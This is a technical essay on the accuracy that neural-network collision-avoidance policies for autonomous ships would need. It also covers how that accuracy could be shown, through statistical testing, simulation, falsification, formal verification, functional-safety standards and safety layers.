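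A regulator might demand a network several times better than the average crew, to allow for undiscovered faults, which many ships might share. *A methodology to define risk matrices* (Bolbot, Theotokatos and colleagues, 2022) reports that IMO recommends making risk criteria ten times stricter for novel designs, but doesn't apply the recommendation because it conflicts with the principle of equivalent safety. A strict limit can also lead to more deaths. If a regulator rejects a network that is twice as safe as the crews it would replace because it isn't ten times as safe, the crewed ships will keep having twice as many collisions as they would with the network.

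Under ALARP, the required accuracy depends on what an improvement costs and how much harm it prevents. Suppose a better network resolves 99.999% of candidates instead of 99.99%. On the illustrative ship, it prevents 0.0225 collisions over 25 years. Suppose also that a collision costs $3 million in repairs and kills an average of 0.1 people outside the uncrewed ship. At the $8.7 million per death that Germany and IACS proposed, preventing one collision is worth $3.87 million. The improvement is worth about $87,000 for one ship, which might not pay for much retraining. But if the developer installs the same network on 500 ships, the improvement is worth about $44 million.

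Under ALARP, a widely used network could therefore have to be much more accurate than a network on a single ship. ALARP also needs an upper limit on risk, because otherwise an owner could defend a dangerous network by showing that it would be expensive to improve. The best limit seems to be the risk under a competent crew, since well-run ships would then not become more dangerous. The risk under an average crew is easier to justify as the limit if the network will replace crews known to be poor.

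### Limits that researchers have proposed

Aviation has long had acceptable failure probabilities that depend on the consequences of a failure. Shipping has few such figures, but Bolbot and colleagues derive one for a crewless 50-metre barge on European inland waterways. Their calculation starts from how many people die at work for each dollar an economy produces:

1. In the countries they examined, about 0.2 workers die per billion dollars of national income. The barge earns about $612,000 a year, which corresponds to 0.00012 deaths a year.
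2. Some accidents kill several people. Allowing for up to 30 deaths in one accident reduces the acceptable frequency of fatal accidents to 0.00003 a year.
3. The frequency becomes intolerable at ten times that level, or 0.0003 a year.
4. They assume that up to ten different failures on the barge could kill someone, so each may use up a tenth of the total. This gives 0.00003 a year, which they round down to 0.00001.

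The limit is therefore one fatal failure of collision avoidance per 100,000 ship-years. Bolbot and colleagues compare this limit with those implied by two other risk matrices, tables that rate a failure by its frequency and severity. The last column applies each limit to a ship that meets ten candidates a year and assumes, pessimistically, that every failure kills someone.

| Basis of the limit | Severe failures allowed per ship-year | Candidates the network must resolve |
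|---|---|---|
| DNV guidance on new technology | 0.05 | 99.5% |
| A matrix from an earlier EMSA study | 0.005 | 99.95% |
| Bolbot and colleagues | 0.00001 | 99.9999% |

The strictest limit is 5,000 times lower than the loosest. The matrices were made for different purposes, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but an owner who could choose between them could justify almost any network. If only one failure in ten killed someone, the strictest limit would require 99.999% accuracy instead of 99.9999%.

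Bolbot and colleagues' limit also depends on debatable choices. Because the calculation starts from revenue, a barge that earned ten times as much would be allowed ten times as many fatal failures. They also judge intuitively that collision avoidance should meet safety integrity level 3 of IEC 61508, for which they give a range of 0.00006 to 0.0006 failures per ship-year. Their own limit of 0.00001 would require a stricter level. The barge figure is a useful example of how to derive a limit, but it would be a mistake to adopt it for a seagoing ship.

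DNV recommends against using probabilities for software failures at all. EMSA's *Specific MASS Concepts & Risk Evaluation Technique Proposed for Testing the RBAT* (2021) explains why DNV gave up on estimating them while developing a risk assessment tool for autonomous ships. Software failures can come from an incomplete specification, an unexpected input or an unnoticed dependency, and there is no reliable way to estimate how likely these are. The tool instead rates how bad the worst outcome would be and how effectively other measures would prevent it. A network that decides alone would probably score badly however accurate it was, because nothing independent could correct it.

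In one respect, the objection is weaker for a learned policy than for conventional software. A developer can run the policy through a million simulated encounters and count the failures, but has no way to count the omissions in a specification. The failure count is valid only for the simulator's mix of encounters, however, and using it to estimate the failure rate at sea is a separate problem.

Other studies estimate related quantities, but not how often a network makes the wrong decision. *Risk informed collision avoidance system design* (Lee, 2023) calculates the probability that a collision-avoidance system fails from the reliability of its components. This helps in deciding whether to install a second radar, but it leaves out cases where every component works and the network still chooses the wrong turn. *A risk comparison framework for autonomous ships navigation* compares manual, remote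 and autonomous control using ranges based on expert judgement, so it can't provide a measured failure rate either.

### A survey craft, a ferry and a tanker

The same failure rate is more dangerous on some ships than on others. One way to adjust for this is to allow every ship the same expected harm per year. If $H$ is the permitted harm and $h$ is the average harm per collision, the highest acceptable failure rate per candidate is

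$$\frac{H}{N \times h}.$$

The illustrative crewless freighter has 0.001 collisions a year, and each kills 0.1 people on average, so $H$ is 0.0001 deaths a year. The other values of $h$ below are invented, and each ship meets ten candidates a year.

| Ship | Average harm per collision, in deaths | Highest failure rate | Candidates that must end safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small uncrewed survey craft | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% |
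| Illustrative freighter | 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.99% |
| Tanker | 0.33 | 1 in 33,000 | 99.997% |
| Passenger ferry | 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 99.999% |

The survey craft is light and slow, so a collision with a freighter would mostly damage the craft. The craft could still kill a kayaker, so 99.9% accuracy might be too low near a beach. An owner might accept lower accuracy far from shore, where the main loss would be expensive instruments.

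For the tanker, 0.1 of the 0.33 represents people and the rest represents oil. The oil portion would result if one collision in 50 caused a spill with $100 million in damage, converted at $8.7 million per death. A tanker carrying a more harmful cargo through a nature reserve would need a lower failure rate than one crossing the open ocean without cargo, even if both used the same network.

The ferry has the strictest requirement because it carries many people, and it may also meet more ships. At 50 candidates a year, the formula would require 99.9998% accuracy, and it is doubtful whether crewed ferries achieve that. A strict equal-harm rule could therefore ban ships that people already accept, presumably because the passengers benefit from the trip. For ferries, a well-run crewed ferry is probably a better starting point than the formula, which mainly shows that the requirement should be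 stricter than for a freighter.

The formula also treats one accident with 100 deaths as equal to 100 accidents with one death each. Bolbot and colleagues make the same assumption but note that some national authorities may want extra protection against large disasters. Such an authority would require an even lower failure rate for the ferry.

### Route decisions

A network that plans voyages can make more errors than one that avoids traffic, because somebody can check the plan before the ship follows it. Suppose a coaster makes 100 voyages a year and its owner accepts one grounding from a bad plan every 1,000 years. Without any check, and if nobody noticed the error during the voyage, the network could produce no more than one dangerous plan in 100,000 voyages. If a check against the chart finds 99% of dangerous plans, the limit rises to one in 1,000. Plans that only waste fuel could be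 much more common.

Software can do part of this checking. The planner by Gezer, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, builds a route from many short legs and gives points along each leg a score between 0 and 1 for every hazard. The score rises with both the probability and the severity of an accident. The planner combines the scores as

$$r = 1 - \prod_h (1-r_h),$$

where $r_h$ is the score for hazard $h$. If a point scores 0.1 for collision and 0.2 for grounding, the combined score is 0.28. With a limit of 0.25, the planner rejects the whole leg, even if the rest of it is perfectly safe. It can't make up for a short dangerous stretch by averaging it with a long safe one.

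Gezer and colleagues demonstrated the planner in a simulated harbour entry. The designer chooses the planner's limit on the score. The score isn't the probability of an accident, so a limit of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of such legs end in an accident. An owner would still need to decide which score is safe enough. The check also applies only to the planned route. A turn made five minutes before a possible collision has to meet the stricter requirement for avoiding traffic.

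A good route can also lower that requirement by reducing the number of candidates the ship meets. In the 20-mile channel, the illustrative ship meets about ten a year if both streams use the middle, but only about 0.6 if they keep to lanes 500 metres apart. A network that resolved 99.9% of candidates in the lanes would collide less often than one that resolved 99.99% in the middle.

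## How could anyone show that a network reaches that accuracy?

Experience at sea could show that a network is accurate enough, but only after about 3,000 ship-years without a collision, and each retraining would largely restart the count. A simulator can run as many encounters overnight, but the result depends on how well it imitates ships, sensors and crews. Deliberate searches for failures can expose particular faults, and mathematical proofs can rule some out, but neither gives a failure rate at sea. With present methods, a developer could probably show that a network avoids a collision in 99% of collision candidates, and perhaps 99.9%, but showing 99.99% would take years of service on many ships.

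### The rule of three

Suppose a network fails in a share $p$ of collision candidates, and each candidate is an independent trial. The chance that it gets through $n$ candidates without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is high, such a clean record is unlikely, so a clean record is evidence that $p$ is low. By convention, statisticians exclude every value of $p$ that would give the record less than a 5% chance. The highest value that remains satisfies

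$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three. After 300 candidates without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the network fails in fewer than 1 in 100 of them. The table applies the rule to the illustrative ship, which meets ten candidates a year.

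| Standard | Failure rate to prove | Candidates without a failure | Ship-years | Time for 500 ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% success | 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 | 3 weeks |
| Average crew | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3,000 | 6 years |
| Competent crew | 0.3 in 10,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 20 years |
| Ten times better than average | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 | 60 years |

A network must be much better than the standard to have a good chance of passing such a test. One that fails in exactly 1 of 10,000 candidates, like the average crew, has only a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 without a failure. A network as good as a competent crew has a 41% chance, and one ten times better than the average crew has a 74% chance. The tester could allow one failure but would then need about 47,000 candidates to reach the same conclusion.

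Candidates are also hard to count at sea. If ships A and B both turn early, nobody can be sure they would have collided. An owner can avoid this problem by counting only collisions, since 3,000 ship-years without one would show a rate below 0.001 per ship-year. But that rate would apply only to the waters where the ships sailed, and crews might also have a rate below 0.001 there.

Such a trial would expose other people to an unproven network. If the network failed in 1 of 1,000 candidates, a fleet of 500 ships would have its first collision after about ten weeks on average. It would have about 30 collisions if the owner let the trial run to the end. The owner could therefore learn fairly quickly that a network was bad, but would need years to confirm that it was good.

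Near misses are more common than collisions, so counting them would give results sooner. To convert that count into a collision rate, we would need to know how many near misses a network has for each collision. The ratio for crews may not apply. A network that doesn't recognise a long tow might pass other ships at comfortable distances for years, then steer straight for the cable between a tug and the vessel it is towing.

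### Why more testing and fixing doesn't solve the problem

Engineers met this problem decades ago in aviation, where a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail on one in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

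The target for ships is less extreme. The average-crew standard of 0.001 collisions a year is about one collision in 8.8 million hours. Butler and Finelli use the term "ultrareliability" for rates below one in ten million hours, so this standard narrowly misses that threshold, while the two stricter standards easily meet it.

Developers normally fix software when it fails, so its failure rate falls over time. Butler and Finelli extrapolated this trend using data from six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. The most common bugs show up first, leaving the rare ones. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give an example from a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures,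 the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what an observer with no prior opinion should conclude from a clean record. If software has run for a time $t_0$ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

After 3,000 ship-years without a collision, the chance of another 3,000 without one is 50%. Anyone who wants to be confident that a much longer period will be free of collisions needs good reasons from outside the test.

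Fixing a fault also weakens the evidence testers have already collected. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, possibly one far worse than the old one. The only way they see to regain confidence is to run the corrected software for a long time without a failure caused by the fix.

This is a bigger problem for a learned policy. An engineer who corrects a hand-written program changes a few lines and can check what else depends on them. Retraining can change every weight, which can change the network's output in encounters it used to handle well. Suppose a network gets through 29,000 candidates, fails when it meets a tow, and is retrained. Replaying the recorded encounters through the new network is well worth doing, but the other ships in a recording cannot react if the new network manoeuvres differently. If the developer releases a new version every year,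 no version will collect 3,000 ship-years unless 3,000 ships use it.

Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and can be tested much faster than real time. Their example would need more than a million years of testing with ten inputs a second, but only 16 days with one input a month and a tenth of a second per test. The exception was of little use to them, because flight controls need inputs far more often than once a month. But a ship that meets ten collision candidates a year does receive inputs rarely, if we count a whole encounter as one input. The tests then have to take place in a simulator.

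### The 55 DNV encounters

One ready-made simulator test, from DNV, has 55 situations in which the ship under test meets one, two or three others. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues describe it in *Generating Structured Set of Encounters for Verifying Automated Collision and Grounding Avoidance*. They chose the situations using historical traffic, interviews with experienced navigators and an analysis of how the COLREGs rules interact. The set covers Rules 2, 8 and 13 to 17.

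MarineLink's *Robosys Validates VOYAGER AI Maritime Autonomy Software* (2026) reports that Robosys took part in a test of its navigation software on these 55 situations at MARIN, a Dutch maritime research institute. The tests also included dense traffic based on AIS data, fishing vessels and randomly generated encounters. The article appears to be the company's own account. It says MARIN obtained performance scores but doesn't give them, and doesn't say whether a neural network chose the manoeuvres. Despite the word "validates" in the title, it says MARIN's testbed can validate such systems only "once mature".

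MARIN's *Autonomy testbed for USVs* (2026), published five months earlier, is similarly cautious, presenting the testbed as a proof of concept and a step towards certification. MARIN used it to score two collision-avoidance systems on safety, rule compliance and operational performance, and to examine whether the scores were specific and explainable enough. A follow-up project is meant to develop the testbed further for certification bodies.

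Passing all 55 situations would prove little about a network's failure rate. If they were a random sample of collision candidates, it would show only that the network succeeds in at least about 95% of candidates. A network that fails in 1 of 100 candidates, and so collides 100 times as often as the average crew, would have a 58% chance of passing all 55. Bonser, of the Australian Maritime College, proposes 80 simulator scenarios that also cover restricted visibility and coastal waters. Passing all 80 would raise the 95% figure to about 96%.

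The 55 situations are not a random sample either. DNV has published them, so a developer can train a network on them, or correct software that fails one and try again. This is acceptable for the rapid "pre-screening" that Pedersen and colleagues intend. Passing shows that a network's basic functions work, and a network that fails should go back to its developer. They also warn that small changes in speed, course or position can completely change how a system behaves, so they supply a program that generates any number of variants. DNV's *maritime schema* provides an open file format that developers and regulators can use to exchange scenarios and results.

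### Simulation at scale

If a computer can simulate a 20-minute encounter in one second, it can run 30,000 encounters in a little over eight hours, and the developer can repeat them after every retraining. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledge that faster and cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. They write that the main doubts now concern other issues, such as whether the simulator and the software that judges the results are completely trustworthy.

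A simulated failure rate is meaningful only if the simulation includes each type of encounter in the same proportion as at sea. The invented policy described earlier fails in 1 of 100 unusual encounters and 1 of 100,000 ordinary ones. If 1% of encounters are unusual and all encounters are collision candidates, the policy fails in about 1.1 of 10,000 encounters.

In 30,000 candidates with this mix, only 300 would be unusual and only about three of those would end in failure, which is too few for a precise estimate. The developer can instead make half of all runs unusual, so that about 150 fail, and correct for this afterwards. This is called importance sampling, and the estimate is

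$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{f_i}{q_i}\,c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 if it doesn't, $f_i$ is how common that kind of encounter is at sea, and $q_i$ is how common it is in the test. Each unusual run has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the 150 failures count as three. The expected result is the same as before, but the typical random error in this part of the estimate falls from 58% to 8%.

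Even with this method, the developer has to test ordinary encounters. The 15,000 ordinary runs will probably contain no failures, and by the rule of three that shows only that the policy fails in fewer than 2 of 10,000 ordinary candidates. The developer would need several hundred thousand ordinary runs to be sure that ordinary encounters add little to the total failure rate. The weights also have to be right. If 2% of real candidates are unusual instead of 1%, the true failure rate is 2.1 in 10,000, nearly double the estimate.

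Testers who mainly want to find faults can choose encounters differently. Bolbot, Gkerekos and colleagues use Sobol sequences, which spread test cases evenly over the range of possibilities, and then cluster the cases. This gives a varied set with fewer runs. But encounters at sea are not evenly spread, so a policy's pass rate on such a set is not its success rate in service.

The simulator's error is the hardest to reduce. Suppose a policy fails 0.5 times per 10,000 simulated candidates, half as often as the average crew. If 1 in 1,000 real candidates contains something the simulator lacks, and the policy fails in a fifth of those, that adds 2 failures per 10,000. The policy then fails 2.5 times as often as the average crew, and no number of simulated runs would reveal it.

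Sea trials can check parts of the simulator without 30,000 collision candidates. Every voyage provides measurements of how quickly the ship turns, how far away the radar detects a small boat and how early other officers react. Cui and colleagues' trials showed how useful this is, because the policy they had trained without random variations in the simulator weaved from side to side on the real boat. But a trial cannot check how the simulator models events that don't happen during it. Other crews are probably the hardest part to model, since their behaviour varies from place to place and they may treat an autonomous ship differently once they recognise it.

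### Searching for encounters that break a rule

Random testing mostly produces encounters that a decent policy handles easily. Falsification instead uses a search algorithm to look for encounters in which the policy breaks a rule. Automating this requires a version of the rule that software can check.

Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, write the rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. Their rule for the give-way vessel in a crossing has this form:

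$$\mathbf{G}\Big(\text{crossing for } t_p \Rightarrow \mathbf{F}_{[t_p,\,t_p+t_m]}(\text{turn}) \wedge \mathbf{F}_{[t_p,\,t_p+2t_m]}(\neg\,\text{collision course})\Big).$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}$ means "at some moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds later", $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". Müller and colleagues set $t_p$ to 60 seconds and $t_m$ to 75. So once a crossing has lasted 60 seconds, the ship has 75 seconds to turn at least 20 degrees to starboard, and 150 seconds to get off the collision course. Two ships are on a collision course if they would pass within 1,800 metres of each other and are less than seven minutes apart at their current closing speed.

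In the encounter between A and B, A's 30-degree turn after five minutes keeps the ships about 2,030 metres apart, so the condition before the arrow never becomes true. A satisfies the formula only because it never applied, which logicians call vacuous satisfaction. If A holds its course instead, the crossing begins seven minutes before the collision, and A can wait until four minutes and 45 seconds before the collision to turn and still satisfy the formula. Six minutes before the collision, A would already have to turn about 70 degrees to pass B at 1,800 metres. Many officers would consider a turn at that point late, so a policy can satisfy this formula without taking the "early" action that Rule 16 requires.

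Formulas for other rules involve similar choices. Pedersen, Vasanthan and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems using Signal Temporal Logic*, cover eight rules, including Rule 17 for the stand-on vessel. In their example, that vessel must hold its course until seven minutes before the closest approach, may then manoeuvre, and must manoeuvre once only five minutes remain. They stress that these limits depend on the ship and the location.

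Such a formula also gives a margin, which is positive if the ship complied and negative if it didn't. If A turns 25 degrees when 20 are enough, its margin is 5 degrees. Müller and colleagues convert these margins into seconds so that angles, distances and speeds are comparable. If the formula doesn't apply to an encounter, the search algorithm changes the encounter until it does. The algorithm then varies the other ship's speed and steering to push the margin below zero. The other ship also has to obey the rules, so any breach is due to the policy.

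Müller and colleagues used the search for training as well as testing. They trained one policy on random encounters and three others on encounters generated by search, each with a different algorithm. In each round, the algorithm generated 16 new encounters, trying up to 320 variants of each to find a breach. It added these 16 to a pool of the latest 1,024. They trained each policy ten times from different starting points, then tested all of them on 10,000 random encounters and 10,000 from the pools.

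| Test encounters | Training | Complied when the rule applied | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 78% | 75% |
| Random | Falsification | 89–90% | 44–47% |
| From the pools | Random | 36% | 26–31% |
| From the pools | Falsification | 72–73% | 26–31% |

Falsification clearly improved compliance, but the gap in the pool encounters is probably larger than the real benefit, because falsification training used encounters from those same pools. The policies trained this way also reached their goal much less often in random encounters. A run lasts 20 minutes and the destination is roughly 8 to 12 kilometres away, so some of these ships may have made a detour and run out of time.

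The experiment also shows that vacuous satisfaction, where a policy counts as compliant because the rule doesn't apply, can inflate its compliance rate. Every policy complied more than 95% of the time across all random encounters, but the policy trained on random encounters did so mainly because the rule applied in only 21% of them.

These percentages are not collision rates at sea, because breaking a rule is not the same as colliding and the search deliberately picks difficult encounters. But a single breach disproves the claim that the policy always obeys the rule, and it gives the developer an example for training.

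Finding no breach is much weaker evidence. Suppose that only 1 in 10,000 variants of an encounter makes a policy fail, and that the other variants give no clue to which one it is. A search with 320 attempts would find the failure about 3% of the time. The margin helps the search only if it shrinks gradually as the encounter gets closer to a failure, but a policy can work well everywhere except in one small range of encounters. The search is also limited to what the simulator can vary. Müller and colleagues simulated two ships in open water and tested only the give-way rules. They left out further ships because several at once can easily force a policy to break one rule to obey another.

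### Proving something about the network itself

Formal verification replaces samples with a calculation that covers every input in a range. Take a tiny network that turns to starboard whenever its output $s$ is positive, where $d$ is the distance to the other ship in nautical miles:

$$s = \max(0,\,3-d) + \max(0,\,d-1) - 0.5.$$

We want to prove that the network turns at every distance from one to three miles. Over that range, each of the two $\max$ terms lies between 0 and 2, so $s$ is at least −0.5. This bound is too low to prove it, because it allows for both terms being zero at the same distance, which never happens. If we split the range at two miles, one of the terms is at least 1 throughout each half, so $s$ is at least 0.5 in both. The network therefore turns at every distance in the range. No number of tests could establish this, because the range contains infinitely many distances.

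The difficulty is the number of splits. Each $\max$ term can be zero or positive, so a network with 300 of them has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, although good software can exclude most of them without checking each one. The classic example of networks this size is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which researchers built from 45 networks with five inputs and 300 hidden units each. In 2017 a team proved several properties of these networks, including that, within certain ranges of distance and speed, most of them would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and flying towards the unmanned one. Newer tools can check much larger networks, at least for simple properties.

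Policies for ships can be about as small. Müller and colleagues' policy has eleven inputs and two ordinary layers of 128 units each. But it has another layer that stores information from earlier inputs, so a proof would have to cover sequences of inputs, not just single ones. A network that reads camera images has many thousands of inputs, and no formula describes all the images that contain a kayak.

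A proof about one decision also establishes little about a whole encounter. A proof that A never collides with B would have to include how A responds to its rudder and everything B might do over 20 minutes. *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) describes formal methods as poorly suited to systems as complex as autonomous vessels, and therefore supports testing by simulation.

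Littlewood and Strigini object more generally to relying on proofs, because a proof may contain an error, and even a correct one applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. A verified policy would still fail to avoid a boat that its sensors had missed. Proofs are probably most useful for ruling out specific blunders, such as a turn to port towards a ship close by on that side. They can show that the policy never makes such a blunder within the stated range, but not whether it gets through 99.99% of candidates.

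### What functional-safety standards accept

IEC 61508, one of the standards applicants can use under the MASS Code, accepts statistical evidence but doesn't rely on it alone. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends probabilistic testing of software, most strongly at safety integrity level 4, the highest, but also acknowledges that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

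The standard's guidance for software with a history of use follows the same logic as the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the factor is 4.6 instead of 3, so about 460,000 hours (53 ship-years) without a failure support a claim of less than one failure in 100,000 hours, the standard's least demanding level for a function in continuous use. At the same confidence, it would take about 4,600 ship-years without a collision to show that a network collides no more often than the average crew.

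Most of the standard's requirements cover how engineers develop and check the software, with stricter practices at higher levels. Littlewood and Strigini consider this reasonable in principle, but note that good practice doesn't guarantee a reliable system. They also found it astonishing that users of the standard still disagreed about what reliability to claim for software that followed the practices for a given level. Inferring reliability from these practices is harder for a learned policy, because a code review covers the program that runs the network but not the weights, on which the choice of manoeuvre depends.

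Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gives a reason to measure failure rates even where a standard doesn't require it. He argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case, so standards are unlikely to make quantification an explicit objective. Developers who only follow the standard may then miss opportunities to reduce risk. His argument applies well to learned policies because a developer with a simulator can count failures after every change and see whether the policy is improving.

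ISO and IEC have also published a technical report on AI in functional safety, TR 5469 (2024), which gives guidance but sets no requirements. It covers using AI inside a safety function and using safety functions without AI to protect equipment that an AI controls. Only the first is possible if the network decides alone, so the evidence would have to come from the network itself.

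## Would a safety layer or a human supervisor lower the accuracy required?

A safety layer would lower the accuracy required of the network, though probably by less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If the layer misses 1 in 100 of the network's failures, and the two fail independently, a network that safely handles 99% of collision candidates would match the average crew. But if one in ten of the network's failures has a cause that also defeats the layer, the network would need to handle about 99.9%. A human supervisor can help with problems that develop slowly, but relying on one would be risky in an encounter that leaves only a few minutes to act.

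### How a safety layer works

A typical safety layer predicts where each available manoeuvre would lead and removes those that would break a rule or bring the ship too close to something. The network then chooses among the rest. Five minutes into the crossing encounter, for example, ship B is three miles north and three miles east of ship A. Suppose the layer predicts B's path using a constant course and speed, and removes any manoeuvre that would bring A within one mile of B or make A cross ahead of B.

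| A's option | Closest distance to B | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30 degrees to port | 1.10 nautical miles | Removed, crosses ahead of B |
| Hold course and speed | 0 | Removed, too close |
| 10 degrees to starboard | 0.37 | Removed, too close |
| 30 degrees to starboard | 1.10 | Allowed |
| 60 degrees to starboard | 2.12 | Allowed |
| Halve the speed | 1.34 | Allowed |

The reward in the earlier example favoured the port turn, so a network trained on it would choose that turn here. The safety layer restricts the network to the last three options, and it takes the one it scores highest. All three are safe if B does what the layer predicts, so a badly chosen reward now delays A instead of putting it in front of B.

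This method is called action masking. In a second method, action projection, the layer replaces the network's choice with the nearest permitted one. If the network chose a 10-degree turn to starboard, the layer would increase it to about 27 degrees, the smallest starboard turn that keeps A a mile from B.

There can also be no manoeuvre that passes the layer's tests. In the earlier encounter with three ships, C was overtaking A half a mile to starboard. That is already less than the one mile required, so every manoeuvre fails the distance test. The designer has to decide in advance what happens then, and that decision matters most in the worst encounters.

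### A guarantee and its assumptions

Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, built a masking layer that provably keeps a learned policy within a formal version of the COLREGs. The policy controls a simulated 175-metre container ship and chooses among combinations of seven accelerations and seven rates of turn. What the layer permits depends on the encounter:

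- If no rule applies, the network may choose any combination.
- If the ship is the stand-on vessel, the only option is to hold course and speed.
- If the ship must give way, the layer searches for manoeuvres that start with a turn of at least 20 degrees within 40 seconds. It accepts one if the ships stay clear of each other throughout and are no longer on a collision course at the end.
- In an emergency, a hand-written controller takes over and the network has no choice at all.

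For the first three cases, the layer assumes that the other ship holds its course or follows the rules. To detect an emergency, it instead calculates every position the other ship could reach in the next three minutes. At the acceleration Krasowski and Althoff allow, that ship could end up about 730 metres from where it would have been had it held its course. If the autonomous ship would touch any of those positions by holding its own course, the emergency controller takes over.

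The policy's manoeuvres are guaranteed to comply with the formal rules but not to prevent collisions, because nobody has proved that the emergency manoeuvre works. Krasowski and Althoff explain that the COLREGs don't define what minimising the risk means, which left them without a precise property to prove.

The guarantee also depends on five assumptions: the ship is on the open sea, with no shoals, traffic lanes or other fixed obstacles; there is only one other ship, and both are under power; the equations for the ship's motion are exact; the layer has the other ship's exact position, course and speed; and no collision-avoidance rule applies at the start. Few busy waters meet the first two assumptions, and no real sensor is free of error. The limit of two ships will be hard to remove, since Krasowski and Althoff argue that the COLREGs contain no clear specification for more than two.

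The researchers trained ten copies of each policy and tested them on 600 constructed encounters and 49 encounters based on recorded traffic off the US coast. The unprotected policy in the table had a COLREGs term in its reward.

| Policy | Encounters | Reached goal | Collided | Rule breaches per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Constructed | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| Layer added after training | Constructed | 47.6% | 0 | 0 |
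| Trained with the layer | Constructed | 86.3% | 0 | 0 |
| Unprotected | Recorded | 84.7% | 0.41% | 0.82 |
| Layer added after training | Recorded | 82.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Trained with the layer | Recorded | 78.2% | 0 | 0 |

When the policy had trained with the layer, the layer prevented every collision and reduced arrivals only modestly. Adding the layer after training nearly halved arrivals in the constructed encounters, probably because, as Krasowski and Althoff suggest, it steers the ship into situations that were rare in training. An owner therefore can't assume that a layer bought separately will work well with an existing network.

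Zero collisions is a strong result for this simulator. If each copy ran every constructed encounter once, there were 6,000 runs, and the rule of three would put the collision rate below 1 in 2,000. The true bound is weaker because the copies shared the same 600 encounters. The other ship also stayed close to its course in all of them, so the tests hardly covered crews that turn the wrong way.

### When the positions are wrong

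Zhang and colleagues dropped the assumption that sensors are perfect. Their tracking software estimates where each nearby boat is and how large the error in that estimate is likely to be. For part of each run, the real measurement errors were about ten times larger than the software assumed, so its error estimate was far too small.

Their method checks that estimate against the measurements. If new measurements keep landing far from where the software predicted, the true error must be larger than it calculated. The size of the mismatch $\Delta$ between the calculated error and the one inferred from the measurements gives a trust factor:

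$$t = \frac{1}{1+\Delta}.$$

$t$ is 1 when there is no mismatch and 0.25 when the mismatch is 3 in normalised units. During training, a moment with $t = 0.25$ has a quarter of the usual influence on the critic, which predicts future reward. This keeps the critic from learning too much from false positions.

The safety layer uses the same comparison at sea. It enlarges the zone around each boat to cover both the calculated error and the inferred one. It also accounts for whether the boat still has room to brake or turn, so it permits some courses that a plain velocity-obstacle check would forbid. Where the rules call for it, the layer shifts the network's choice to starboard. It then picks the permitted thrust and turning force closest to that choice.

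In tests with three to ten other boats, the network on its own succeeded in 83.6% of runs, rising to 88.0% with an existing type of safety layer and 93.6% with the new one. In one run with ten boats, the existing layer could find no permitted correction from 2.7 seconds onwards, and the boat collided at 3.9 seconds. The new layer began correcting the course after 0.1 seconds and avoided the collision.

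This layer also has a proof, but it covers only one other boat and assumes that a permitted action always exists. In dense traffic, the software may relax the safety limit at a penalty, because otherwise it might find no solution. The layer also can't help with a boat that the tracker has missed entirely, because it relies on the same tracker as the network and so has no measurements to compare or zone to enlarge.

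### From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 900

Suppose the network would fail in a share $p$ of collision candidates without the layer, and the layer misses a share $m$ of ordinary failures. A share $\beta$ of the failures has a common cause that always defeats both. The share of candidates that ends in a collision is then

$$p\,[\beta + (1-\beta)\,m].$$

With $p$ and $m$ both at 1 in 100 and no common cause, this is 1 in 10,000, the rate for average crews. If 10% of failures have a common cause, it rises to 0.01 × 0.109, or about 1 in 900. The table shows the results for the illustrative ship and the accuracy its network would need to match the average crew behind the same layer.

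| Failures with a common cause | Collisions per candidate | One collision every | Network accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 years | 99% |
| 1% | 1 in 5,000 | 500 years | 99.5% |
| 10% | 1 in 900 | 90 years | 99.91% |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 20 years | 99.98% |

Improving the layer's logic does little once most of the remaining collisions have causes that defeat both the network and the layer. If 10% of the network's failures have such a common cause, improving the layer until it catches all the others only reduces collisions from 1 in 900 to 1 in 1,000. Giving the layer its own radar would probably help more, because it might then detect the kayak that the network's cameras missed. The layer should also have its own way of determining the ship's position, since a false satellite position could mislead both systems. A shared power supply or computer is another common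 cause, and so is a shared assumption that other ships will hold their course.

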